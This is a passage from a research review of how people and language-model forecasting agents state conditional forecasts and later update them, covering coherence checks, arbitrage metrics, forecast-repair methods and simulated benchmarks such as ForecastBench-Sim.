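Every group moved too little on average, and people who imagined a single colour moved least. Their exponent was 0.63, compared with 0.76 for people who saw the ball. For the bags above, these correspond to answers of about 75% and 79%. On these averages, a person who imagined one colour and later saw it would move about a fifth further in log-odds than they had announced. The difference in α between people who saw the ball and people who imagined both colours could be due to chance (p = 0.243), but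 the difference in their average error is significant.

The last column of the table shows a worse kind of mistake. If a blue ball makes bag A more likely, an orange one must make it less likely (conservation of expected evidence), but some people raised their probability for A in both cases or lowered it in both. Aina and colleagues could check for this in every group because participants saw some pairs of bags twice, with the labels swapped.

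Before the experiment, 38 academic economists predicted how answering for both colours would compare with seeing the ball. Only one expected answering for both colours to make people less accurate, and 14 expected it to help.

Comparing the two colours helped only when the bags were mirror images, meaning that blue was exactly as strong evidence for A as orange was for B. For these bags, people who imagined both colours were about as accurate as people who saw the ball. Other bags were lopsided. For example, if 95% of the balls in A and 30% of those in B are blue, a blue ball makes A 76% likely, while an orange ball makes B 93% likely. In about 14% of the answer pairs for lopsided bags, participants gave nearly the same number for both colours, as if the bags were mirror images. These pairs accounted for all of the rise in error as the bags became more lopsided.

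This analysis changed how the researchers interpreted their results. A year earlier, *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2023) reported the same data and attributed the harm to hypothetical thinking. It noted that comparison helped only with mirror-image bags, but treated this as a qualification. The 2024 version gives two causes: people find imagined evidence less informative, and they struggle to compare cases when the evidence is lopsided.

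### Psychologists who predicted their own revisions

In *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, McDiarmid (2021) had the same research psychologists make conditional forecasts and then revise them after a real event, which neither experiment above did. The study analysed answers from 1,096 psychologists, who each read descriptions of up to three published findings and estimated the probability that each effect was real and not trivially small.

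A randomly chosen group then read the plan for a new attempt to replicate each finding. They predicted what they would believe after each of six possible results, from an effect in the wrong direction to a very large one. Between a year and eighteen months later, they read the actual results and gave a new probability, without a reminder of their earlier answers. McDiarmid estimated each person's prediction for the actual result by interpolating between their predictions for the two nearest possible results. A control group made no predictions, to check whether predicting affected how people later updated.

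| Average probability that the effect is real | Results that should lower it | Results that should raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the replication | 63% | 68% |
| Predicted | 31% | 70% |
| After the replication | 28% | 80% |
| By Bayes' rule | 5% | 97% |

The last row is calculated from each psychologist's own prior, on the assumption that they trust the replication. The psychologists moved too little by that standard, but further than they had predicted. McDiarmid had expected them to move less than they predicted, because people who want to protect their beliefs might promise larger revisions than they later make.

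The gap for disappointing results is only about 3 points, so it is safer to conclude that psychologists moved at least as far as they had predicted. The 10-point gap for encouraging results is harder to dismiss, but it may have arisen because the actual reports contained details that the imagined results lacked, such as a confidence interval, or because the psychologists had learned other things in the meantime.

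Noise in people's first answers could also contribute, because McDiarmid sorted the cases into the two columns partly by those answers. A psychologist who happened to answer too low in the first survey was more likely to end up in the right-hand column, and probably made low predictions that day too. A year later, their answer would tend to return to its usual level and look like an overshoot. This can't explain everything, because for most findings nearly all the psychologists belonged in the same column.

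None of these three studies selected people for their forecasting skill, but two provide limited evidence on whether ability helps. Aina and colleagues gave participants a short cognitive reflection test, in which the obvious answers are wrong. High scorers made smaller errors overall, but there was no clear sign that imagining the ball harmed them less. Among McDiarmid's psychologists, those who considered themselves experts on confirmation bias and motivated reasoning revised their beliefs no more than the others.

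### Why a supposition may count for less

Aina and colleagues argue that imagined evidence seems less informative than real evidence, so a person who imagines a blue ball answers as if blue balls were a weaker clue to the bag. This explanation fits the low α well, but they inferred it from the answers and didn't ask participants how informative the ball seemed. Since both bags started at 50%, the same answers could come from people who stuck to the prior, or who fell back on 50% because they were unsure. People who imagined one colour also found the task harder and were less consistent when the same bags reappeared, which suggests that confusion plays a part.

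The people who imagined the ball's colour don't seem to have tried less hard than those who saw it. They took 31 seconds per round, compared with 27, even though their answer affected their pay only if the imagined colour turned out to be the real one.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from a failure of imagination. They ask readers to consider what else they would believe if lions were roaming their neighbourhood. This is easy to understand, but its consequences are hard to work out without being in the situation. Similarly, someone who supposes that unemployment is high may think only of the central bank, while someone who reads that it is high may also think about tax revenue, the next election and what the bank's governor said last month.

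Experiments on decisions support this explanation. Niederle and Vespa (2023), in *Cognitive Limitations*, review a voting game in which a computer draws a ball from a jar of seven red and three blue balls. The participant and two computer players vote on its colour, and the participant wins a prize if the majority is right. One computer player always votes red and the other always votes for the true colour. The participant's vote matters only if the two disagree, which happens only when the ball is blue, so the participant should vote blue.

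About 15% of participants voted correctly. When they saw the computer players' votes first, about three-quarters voted correctly in cases where their vote mattered. When they went back to voting without this information, only 20% did. Most could work out what a disagreement meant when they saw one, but didn't do so when they had to imagine it.

People also underestimate how much evidence will change someone else's beliefs. In the experiments in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2026), participants predicted smaller revisions than the other person actually made, and smaller than their own. But when both people started from the same belief, participants expected the other person's belief to stay the same on average, so their predictions still satisfied the martingale property.

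### What this predicts for language models

If models have picked up these habits from human text, their stated conditional forecasts should be too close to their prior forecasts, and they should update more than they said they would. In the rate-cut example, an agent that started at 40% would say in March that high unemployment would move it to 55%, then answer 70% in May, the reverse of what it did before.

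This prediction extrapolates from people and might not hold for language models. Seeing a ball and imagining one are very different experiences for a person, but a language model receives both as text. "Suppose unemployment is above 5%" and "Unemployment is above 5%" differ by one word, so a model may treat them almost identically. Supposing and learning could still differ for a forecasting agent that had only a one-line condition in March but reads whole articles about the real figure in May.

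People may also write about conditionals differently from how they answer questions in a laboratory. Columnists rarely make timid predictions about what will happen if the other party wins, and few writers publish a conditional probability and later report their revised one. A model might therefore learn to make bold conditional forecasts. The question could also make its forecast bolder by singling out X as important, whereas in May the news about X may be one item among dozens of search results. A model that reacts too weakly to real news would also revise its forecast less than it said it would, even if its conditional forecast was too timid.

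The format of the question may also matter. FutureSearch's system forecasts the outcome with and without the condition together, just as one of Aina and colleagues' groups answered for both colours. For people, answering both together removed the extra error only when the two cases were mirror images, and most conditions in real forecasts are lopsided. In the rate-cut example, the forecast should rise by 30 points if unemployment is high but fall by only 10 if it is low. An agent that treated the two cases as mirror images might answer 60% and 20%. Weighted by the probability of each case, these average to 30% instead of the agent's prior forecast of 40%.

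## Coherence checks on forecasts made at one time

Researchers have built large automated tests to catch contradictions like the one just described, in which branches of 60% and 20% average to 30% instead of 40%. These tests show how well a model's conditional forecasts fit its other forecasts, but they only cover forecasts made before X happens.

### Ten rules and the questions behind them

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested language models against ten rules of probability. Each rule links the answers to two or more questions.

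| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(X) + P(not X) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(X) = P(Y), if X and Y mean the same |
| Consequence | P(X) ≤ P(Y), if X implies Y |
| And | P(X and Y) is no higher than P(X) or P(Y), and no lower than P(X) + P(Y) − 1 |
| Or | P(X or Y) is no lower than P(X) or P(Y), and no higher than their sum |
| And-or | P(X) + P(Y) = P(X or Y) + P(X and Y) |
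| But | P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y and not X) |
| Conditional | P(X) × P(Y given X) = P(X and Y) |
| Chained conditional | P(X) × P(Y given X) × P(Z given X and Y) = P(X and Y and Z) |
| Expected evidence | P(Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X) + P(not X) × P(Y given not X) |

The last rule is conservation of expected evidence, applied to numbers the model states on the same day.

The researchers began with 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and about 2,600 that language models had written from news articles. All of them resolved between May and August 2024, after the tested models' training data ended, so the researchers could also measure accuracy. To build the linked questions, they first had a language model rate how relevant candidate questions were to each other, to avoid pairings such as SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice harvest. They then had GPT-4o write the combined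 questions, with full criteria for a "yes", and used another model call to filter out any that lacked the intended logical relation.

In one set of four questions, the first two are whether the space industry's annual revenue will pass $1 trillion by the end of 2027 and whether the Democrats will win the US House of Representatives in 2026. The other two repeat the revenue question, once on the condition that the Democrats win and once on the condition that they don't. The model answers each question without seeing the other three. Most models answered 500 such sets for each check. They worked from a prompt alone and could not search the web, so these results are for language models rather than full forecasting agents.

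### From a contradiction to a guaranteed profit

Paleka and colleagues measure how serious a contradiction is with an arbitrage metric, the largest profit a trader could guarantee from it. The metric is zero when the forecasts are coherent. The trader deals with an automated market whose prices start at the model's forecasts and move with each trade, whereas the bookmaker in the Dutch book argument traded at fixed prices. Moving the price of an event from p to p′ earns the trader ln(p′/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1−p′)/(1−p)) if it doesn't. Either amount can be negative. A bet on a conditional question pays nothing if the condition is false.

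Suppose the agent gives high unemployment a 25% chance and a rate cut a 70% chance if unemployment is high. Asked separately, it gives both events together a 10% chance. The conditional check requires 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175, so the third forecast is 7.5 points too low. The trader's best response is to move the three prices to 21.2%, 62.8% and 13.3%, which do satisfy the rule. The trader's profits, in cents and rounded, are:

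| Price moved | High unemployment, rate cut | High unemployment, no cut | Unemployment not high |
|---|---|---|---|
| High unemployment, 25% to 21.2% | −16.53 | −16.53 | +4.96 |
| Rate cut if unemployment is high, 70% to 62.8% | −10.84 | +21.49 | 0 |
| Both events, 10% to 13.3% | +28.59 | −3.75 | −3.75 |
| Total | +1.21 | +1.21 | +1.21 |

For this check, Paleka and colleagues derive an exact formula. If c is the product P(X) × P(Y|X) and j is the forecast for both events together, then

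guaranteed profit = −2 ln( √(c × j) + √((1−c) × (1−j)) )

A set of forecasts counts as a failure if the profit is at least one cent. A model that gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance only just fails, because a trader could earn about one cent from it. Smaller gaps are enough when the probabilities are near 0% or 100%. For example, a product of 3% and a joint forecast of 0.5% fail, although they are only 2.5 percentage points apart.

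The expected-evidence check has no such formula, but we can find the profit numerically. The agent that answered 60% and 20% fails, with a profit of 1.1 cents. The incoherent agent from the first section, whose branches averaged 47.5%, would pass, with a profit of only 0.6 cents. A pass therefore means that the forecasts are roughly coherent, which allows for some noise in the model's answers.

### What the checks found in 2024

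The table gives some results for o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model that newer models have long since surpassed. It also shows the correlation between the size of the arbitrage violations and the Brier score across all the forecasters. A positive correlation means that less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | o1-mini failures, forecasting sites | o1-mini failures, news | Correlation with Brier score, forecasting sites | Correlation with Brier score, news |
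|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

o1-mini also failed more than half of the paraphrase checks, which contain no conditional, so the 41% and 66% failure rates are not clear evidence that it couldn't handle conditionals. A model whose answers change with the wording, or from one run to the next, will often fail any check that requires two numbers to match. This instability probably accounts for a good deal of both rates.

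The conditional check tracked accuracy much better than the expected-evidence check did. One likely reason is that a poor forecaster can easily pass the expected-evidence check. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to everything satisfies it, since 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The same answers fail the conditional check badly, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5, and a trader could earn 6.9 cents from them. To pass the conditional check, a model has to give a suitably low probability to two events both happening. A model that drifts towards 50% when unsure won't do this, and that drift often worsens its Brier score too.

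A model can also pass the expected-evidence check by ignoring the condition. If it forecasts a 40% chance of a rate cut overall, and the same chance whether or not unemployment is high, the branches average to 40%. Ignoring the condition may be sensible when the topics are unrelated, like the space industry and the House of Representatives, but unemployment affects interest rates. Results for the smaller GPT-4o-mini fit this explanation. On news questions, it failed 88% of the conditional checks but only 27% of the expected-evidence checks, fewer than o1-mini.

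The contrast is less clear under the researchers' second measure, which compares each contradiction with the random error expected from a forecaster that estimates probabilities by simulation. With this measure, the correlation between expected-evidence violations and the Brier score was 0.77 on the forecasting sites' questions but only 0.06 on the news questions. For violations of the conditional check, the correlations were 0.87 on the forecasting sites' questions and 0.69 on the news questions.

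All these correlations come from very few forecasters. Paleka and colleagues list 15, several of which are the same model with and without an instruction to reason first, and they left out any that did worse than always answering 50%. Even with 14 independent forecasters, a measured correlation of 0.20 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7, and one of 0.92 with a true value from about 0.76 to 0.97. Stronger models also tend to do better across tasks. Errors on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38. Conditional coherence tracked the Brier score more closely than MMLU errors did, but this doesn't mean that making a model more coherent would make it more accurate.

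Later work supports the link between coherence and accuracy. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock, using 100 combinations of stock and date. They put 14 overlapping questions to each model in separate sessions, then computed the largest profit per dollar staked that a trader could guarantee from the answers. This profit ranged from 0.2 to 20 cents across models, while Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. Ranking the models by guaranteed profit and by Brier score gave similar orders, with a correlation of 0.91. Guaranteed profit distinguished 101 of the 105 pairs of models with statistical confidence, compared with 32 for the Brier score.

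Andrews and Sarkar found that adding irrelevant details to the prompt could make forecasts ten times less coherent, and that a news headline about the company also made them significantly worse. They asked no conditional questions, but the result matters for updating because an agent that forecasts in March and again in May will have read different material each time. If irrelevant text shifts its answers, it will show an update gap even when nothing it read should have changed its forecast.

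### Forecasts that obey the rules but don't fit together

By 2026, some testers found plain logical checks too easy for the best agents. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* describes an agent that gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These forecasts break none of the ten rules, since Austria is one such country and 7 is less than 8. But dividing 7% by 8% gives an absurd conditional forecast that the agent never had to state, an 88% chance that Russia invades Austria if it invades any European country other than Ukraine.

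FutureSearch has a language model review all of an agent's forecasts, look for clashes like this one and revise the numbers. The average size of the revisions measures how inconsistent the original forecasts were. FutureSearch tested nine agents on 1,430 pastcast questions that all nine had answered. An agent built on Claude Opus 5 needed the least revision, 0.96 percentage points per question, and was also the most accurate. One built on Claude Sonnet 5 needed the most, 2.04 points, and was the least accurate. Across the nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. The consistency measure distinguished 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, compared with 22 for the Brier score.

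The company has a commercial interest in the result, and it tested agents in its own system using its own questions and reviewing model. With only nine agents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.97. A more basic problem is that the score depends on what the reviewing model rates as plausible. An agent whose forecasts already match those of a well-informed reviewer will need little revision and will also tend to be accurate, even if its forecasts are no more coherent than other agents' forecasts.

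The revised forecasts were more accurate for all nine agents, significantly so for four, with Brier scores improving by up to 0.0031. The reviewer may have improved accuracy by removing real inconsistencies, or simply by being a good second forecaster. Asking the reviewer to revise each forecast without seeing the others would help separate the two explanations.

### Repairing incoherent forecasts

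The arbitrage calculation also produces coherent forecasts to replace the original ones. In the example above, the trader's final prices of 21.2%, 62.8% and 13.3% satisfy the conditional check. Paleka and colleagues used this calculation to build ArbitrageForecaster, which generates questions related to the original, collects the model's forecasts for all of them and returns a corrected forecast for the original question.

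The corrected answers can still disagree, because the program generates new related questions each time. Suppose a model answers 50%, 60% and 70% to three successive rewordings of a question. The program corrects the first answer using the second, and the second using the third, which gives about 55% and 65%. Repeating the process can bring the answers closer together, but each round multiplies the number of model calls. Four rounds with all ten checks would cost about $2,500 per question, even with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model.

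The researchers therefore tried only a few checks. Four rounds of correction for negation reduced GPT-4o-mini's failures on that check from 43% to 9%, but its failures on the conditional check rose from 88% to 96%, and its Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. Four corrections with the expected-evidence check made violations smaller on most checks and improved the Brier score to 0.173, but the model still failed 87% of the conditional checks. Overall, Paleka and colleagues found no reliable gains in accuracy or on checks they hadn't corrected for.

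A correction based only on the numbers can't identify which forecast was wrong. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, give the example of a model that assigns a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The smallest correction that removes the contradiction sets both to 45%. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, this makes the first forecast wrong when it had been right.

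Yuan and colleagues at MIT and the investment firm Bridgewater try to solve this by using the reasoning behind each forecast. Claude Opus 4.7 first writes questions related to the original one, such as its opposite, the other possible outcomes, and stricter or looser versions. GPT-5.1 researches and answers all of them. A smaller model trained for this task then reads all the questions, answers and explanations together and gives each question a new probability. Its training rewards accuracy and consistency, and discourages large departures from the original forecasts.

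On 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, this method improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and reduced inconsistency by 82–90%, depending on the measure. The smallest numerical correction that removed every contradiction improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. The trained model improved it by only 2.7% when it had no access to the explanations.

The explanations clearly matter, but consistency may have contributed little to the gain in accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues dropped the reward for consistency, the Brier score improved by 9.7%. When they gave the model ten runs of the same question instead of a group of related questions, it improved by 8.9%. Neither figure differs significantly from 9.3%. Most of the gain seems to come from reading several explanations, whether they concern the same question or different ones.

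The original GPT-5.1 forecasts were also far less coherent than FutureSearch's remarks about frontier agents suggest. On the negation check, the forecasts for an event and its opposite should sum to 100%, but they typically missed by about 22 points (a mean squared error of 0.047). Most of this error was run-to-run noise. Averaging ten runs reduced the squared error by 76%, which implies that noise made up about 85% of it if the runs were independent. For questions with several possible outcomes, averaging reduced the error by only 21%, so most of that error was systematic. Measured update gaps would also contain both noise and systematic error, and averaging reduces only the noise.

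Training might work better than correcting forecasts afterwards. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites work by Chandak and colleagues, who trained a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions. The model then violated Paleka and colleagues' checks less, even though the training hadn't targeted consistency. The Bridgewater and MIT method covers only opposites, complete lists of outcomes, and stricter or looser versions of a question, so it doesn't yet address conditional forecasts.

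### Conditionals read from inside the model

The studies above use the probabilities a model writes. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) instead estimate probabilities from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a sentence. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from these numbers whether a statement is true, false or neither. The statements are about facts, such as which country a city is in, rather than future events.

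Dies and colleagues obtain conditional probabilities in two ways. In the direct method, they apply a probe to a sentence of the form "Given x, P" and use its estimate of the probability that the sentence is true. In the joint method, they apply a probe to "x and P", estimate the probability of each combination of truth values, and calculate the conditional probability from those. Across 12 open-weight models, the two methods ranked beliefs in broadly similar ways but gave quite different probabilities. In the joint method, even swapping the order of x and P changed the estimates.

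The direct estimates were almost never exactly coherent. For every combination of model and subject, at most 0.21% of statement pairs met all the conditions. But making the estimates coherent typically required changing each probability by only 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points.

Dies and colleagues used these conditionals to calculate the graded stability of a belief. This is the share of other statements, among those the model doesn't reject, that the model can suppose while the belief stays above a threshold. They then argued with the models about pairs of beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's confidence in the less stable beliefs moved more on average. The uncertainty was large, and only 11 of the 36 results were clearly in that direction.

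This links a model's conditionals to its later behavior, which coherence checks don't do. However, in the challenges, a user disagreed with the model but didn't tell it that x was true. The results therefore show which beliefs tend to move under pressure, but not whether a belief moves to the probability given in the model's conditional.

### Why a pass doesn't predict the update

None of these checks uses a forecast from May. Paleka and colleagues say they left out a separate check for Bayesian updates because their checks on conditional probabilities already cover it. This is true for an agent that conditionalizes, but we want to know whether language models do.

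Coherence also puts few limits on the conditional forecast. Suppose the agent gives high unemployment a 25% chance and a rate cut a 40% chance. It could put the chance of a rate cut at 70% with high unemployment and 30% without it, or at 10% and 50%, or at 100% and 20%. All three pairs average to 40% when weighted by the chance of high unemployment, and each can pass every check if the agent gives a matching probability that both events happen. If in May the agent puts a rate cut at 55% and no rate cut at 45%, those forecasts are also coherent, whichever pair it gave in March.

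An agent can also pass these checks in ways that don't affect how it later responds to news. It might multiply 25% by 70% when asked for the probability of both events, or a separate program might adjust its March numbers after it has answered. Neither step happens when the agent reads the unemployment report in May and writes a new forecast.

Failing the conditional check is more informative. The agent that gave 25% for high unemployment, 70% for a rate cut if unemployment is high, and 10% for both has made two different conditional forecasts. It stated 70%, but its other two forecasts imply 40% (10% divided by 25%). Whatever it forecasts in May will be at least 15 points from one of them.

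## How good are the conditional forecasts themselves?

An agent that gives a rate cut a 55% chance in May, after stating 70% in March, may have corrected a bad forecast. If its conditional forecasts are usually poor, many of its departures from them will be improvements. Researchers know much less about the accuracy of conditional forecasts than of ordinary ones.

### Older models did worse, by an unknown amount

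In a test at the Forecasting Research Institute in about late 2025, models did significantly worse on conditional questions. The institute doesn't seem to have published the test. Alexander reports the result from conversations with people there, but gives no scores, sample sizes or model names. The models apparently didn't fully understand conditional questions, and Alexander's contacts expected this to improve gradually as models became more capable. In November 2026, they thought models were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, but they wouldn't guess how models compared with an average person. The institute is preparing a benchmark that should give a better answer within a few months.

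The closest published figures come from the first version of the institute's benchmark, described in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Half of its questions for language models combined two events. A model had to give a probability for each of four cases: both events happen, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. Conditional forecasts can be calculated from these probabilities, although the models weren't asked for them directly.

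The superforecasters never saw the combined questions. Karger and colleagues estimated their answers by treating the two events in each pair as unrelated and multiplying the separate forecasts. This probably understates what people can do, since some pairs are clearly connected, such as a recession and a record high for the stock market. Even so, the models fell further behind when the combined questions were included. On ordinary questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 and the best model 0.122, a gap of 0.026. With the combined questions, the scores were 0.076 and 0.130, a gap of 0.054.

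The models could have used the same shortcut by multiplying their own forecasts. Instead, they fell much further behind a method that ignores every connection between events, which suggests that the form of the question was part of the problem. Much better models have since replaced them, but the newer results on ForecastBench don't show whether the problem remains. By October 2025, according to Bastani and colleagues, each round contained 250 questions from data series and 250 from forecasting platforms, with no combinations.

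Conditional forecasts are also harder to score. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes between being correct for conditions that can be observed and for those that can't. Climate scientists, for example, project temperatures under several scenarios for air pollution, but at most one of them will happen. To get 100 forecasts that can be scored, a tester needs about 400 if each condition has a 25% chance of occurring, and more than 6,000 if each has a 1.5% chance.

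### An accurate forecast that misleads

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* includes a forecast with an unlikely condition. The company asked Claude Opus 5 for the probability that an event caused mainly by AI would do more than $1 billion in damage. Its forecast was 62% if the United States passed a law before the end of 2026 pausing the training of frontier AI, and 8% if it didn't.

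The model gave the law only a 1.5% chance. According to its explanation, Congress and the president would pass the law so quickly only after a severe shock, which would probably also involve large damages. Someone deciding whether to support a pause might misread the forecast as meaning that a pause would make a disaster about eight times more likely.

Some invented numbers show that these forecasts are compatible with a pause that has no effect at all. Suppose a shock has a 2.2% chance, and a disaster has a 90% chance with a shock and a 7% chance without one, whether or not there is a pause. If 66% of pauses follow a shock, the chance of a disaster given a pause is

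0.66 × 0.90 + 0.34 × 0.07 = 0.62

If someone could impose a pause without waiting for a shock, the shock would keep its original 2.2% chance:

0.022 × 0.90 + 0.978 × 0.07 = 0.09

The 62% is P(Y|X). The 9% is written P(Y|do(X)), the probability of Y if someone intervenes to make X happen.

FutureSearch considers 62% a well-reasoned answer to the question asked, and a test of updating should use it too. But even an agent that updated perfectly would probably never return to 62%, because when a pause becomes law, anyone who reads the news will know whether there was a shock. With the numbers above, the agent should then go to 90% or 7%.

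FutureSearch sells what it calls decision forecasts, which are meant to answer the other question. It tells the agent to imagine being in the room with the person deciding, and to forecast the outcome separately under each option. The agent should include how other people would realistically react, since a public grant, for example, may attract more donors. FutureSearch limits the method to cases where a specific person is deciding, supplies the relevant context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. These conditions fit a grant application but not an act of Congress, and the company says it hasn't fixed the problem in the pause example.

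The company's evidence that this works is its own reading of the agent's reasoning. The track record it cites is for the underlying forecaster, not for causal forecasts. Alexander describes another approach, in which an agent makes many conditional forecasts that include possible common causes, such as the state of the economy before an election. The agent can then compare cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but manageable for a model. At least one company does something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works. The approach would fail if the agent left out an important common cause.

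### Changing one thing in a saved game

We can't see what would have happened in the real world if people had chosen differently, but in a computer game we can load a saved position, change one thing and play on. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) does this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations found cities, develop technologies and fight each other. Software plays all the sides.

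A model receives a report on the game at turn 60. One such report is about 300 lines long, with six maps and tables showing each civilization's money, cities, technologies and armies over time. The model then answers questions about later turns, from 90 to 270, such as whether a civilization called the Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. It can't search for the answer, because the rest of the game exists only on the researchers' computers.

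The benchmark allows for three kinds of forecast:

- P(Y), an ordinary forecast of what will happen in the game.
- P(Y|X), which researchers could score by collecting many games and looking at those where X happened by itself.
- P(Y|do(X)), which they score by editing the saved game to make X true and then continuing it.

A civilization that becomes a Republic on its own must first have discovered the required technology, so it is probably ahead in science. Editing the saved game makes a civilization a Republic without giving it this lead. Lee and colleagues have not yet released questions about conditions that arise without editing, so their results on conditions cover only edited games.

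Lee and colleagues tried two edits to the game, changing a civilization's government to a Republic and giving it 500 gold. The gold is a large gift, since in the example game the Swiss had 455 gold at turn 60 and the Komi had 261. Each model made a baseline forecast without being told of the change, and a conditional forecast after being told. Lee and colleagues compared both with what happened in the edited game. A model's intervention gain is positive if its conditional forecast was closer to that outcome than its baseline forecast.

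Suppose a model forecasts a 40% chance that a civilization will have more than 25 cities, and a 60% chance if it becomes a Republic. If the civilization passes 25 cities in the edited game, the squared errors are 0.36 and 0.16, so the gain in Brier score is 0.20. If it doesn't, the gain is −0.20.

The average gain was positive for all nine models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the Republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. So the conditions seem to have improved the models' forecasts on average, although the paper gives no margins of error for these figures.

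A positive gain doesn't mean a conditional forecast was good. If gains are measured in Brier score, a model that should have moved from 40% to 80% but stopped at 45% would have an expected gain of about 0.04, which is typical of these results. A model could also gain without understanding the condition. Suppose it gives 90% to events that happen 60% of the time, and an unfamiliar condition makes it cautious enough to answer 80%. Its expected Brier score improves from 0.33 to 0.28, a gain of 0.05, even if the condition makes no difference to the game.

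Overconfidence of this kind is plausible here. On the ordinary yes-or-no questions, the nine models had average Brier scores between 0.220 and 0.313, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. The models made almost no errors on questions about turn 60 itself, so misreading the reports doesn't explain their poor scores.

Lee and colleagues checked whether the wording of a condition affects forecasts regardless of its content. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the nine models, with an empty condition in place of the real one. Its Brier score was 0.165 with the empty condition, 0.169 with no condition, and 0.360 with the real condition, the change to a Republic. They conclude that the model responded to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if".

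This seems right, but a score of 0.360 is much worse than always answering 50%, and the other nine models had positive gains, so Opus's result needs explaining. The change of government may have altered the games so much that Opus's baseline forecasts would have done even worse in the edited versions, in which case its gain was positive too. Or Opus may have overreacted to the condition and would have done better to ignore it. Lee and colleagues don't specify whether they scored the 0.169 and the 0.360 on the same outcomes, so we can't tell which explanation is right. If Opus overreacted, an agent like it should abandon its conditional forecast when the event happens.

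Lee and colleagues call these pilots demonstrations rather than a full benchmark. The pilots cover only two edits to one game, so they can't show how accurate conditional forecasts are in general. They also don't show whether models keep to their conditional forecasts, because no model made a new forecast after the change had become part of its report.

*WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a second simulated benchmark, uses simulators of real systems to produce series of numbers, then asks models how a series will respond to an event. Some events repeat values already seen in the series' history, and others go beyond that range. Frontier language models had the best scores overall, but every model did much worse on events outside the range. Accuracy on these events also fell when more variables changed at once, and improved when the history contained more past events. If the same is true of real-world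 events, an agent's conditional forecasts will be least reliable for unprecedented conditions, which are also the ones it would learn most from if they occurred.

### Forecasting both branches in one run

FutureSearch produces its two branches together because separate runs could find different evidence. If only one run found a pessimistic article, the resulting difference between the forecasts would look like an effect of the condition.

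In the rate-cut example, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of about 14 points, enough to hide a real effect of 5 or 10 points. In a joint run, both forecasts rely on the same articles and share a single written explanation, so many of their errors should be the same and cancel out when one forecast is subtracted from the other. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation would fall to about 6 points.

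But the errors cancel only when one forecast is subtracted from the other. If a pessimistic article lowers both forecasts by 10 points, the agent will still estimate the effect of the condition correctly, but both forecasts will be 10 points too low. If the agent doesn't find the article in a later run, there will be an update gap of 10 points. Joint forecasting is therefore more useful for comparing scenarios than for relying on either forecast on its own.

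FutureSearch also tells customers that nearly identical branches are "a real finding" that the condition doesn't bear on the outcome. But an agent that ignored the condition would also give the same number in both branches.

### Which news is worth having

Some conditional forecasts can't be scored for years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard of forecasts by four frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. In September 2026, their median forecast was a 0.47% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the population by 2030. The models also forecast how the best AI model would score in March 2027 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its risk estimate rose by a typical factor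 of 1.42, which would take the median to about 0.67%.

Whether or not a catastrophe happens, one outcome can hardly show whether 0.67% was a better forecast than 0.47%. But a conditional forecast is still useful if it identifies which news would change the forecasters' minds. Value of information measures this, and depends on how far a piece of news would move a forecast and how likely the news is.

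One way to measure the value of a piece of news is by how much it would improve the forecaster's expected Brier score. In the rate-cut example, a forecast of 40% has an expected score of 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24, if the probability is right. After the unemployment figure comes out, the forecast will be either 70% or 30%, and both have an expected score of 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. The figure therefore improves the expected score by 0.03. Knowing for certain whether the bank would cut rates would improve it by the full 0.24, so the unemployment figure provides 12.5% of the maximum improvement.

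Learning whether a rare event happened can be worth much less, even if the event would change the forecast more. Suppose a financial crash has a 1% chance and would make a rate cut 95% likely. Without a crash, the forecast would fall only slightly, to 39.4%. Learning whether there was a crash is worth about 0.003, or 1.3% of the maximum.

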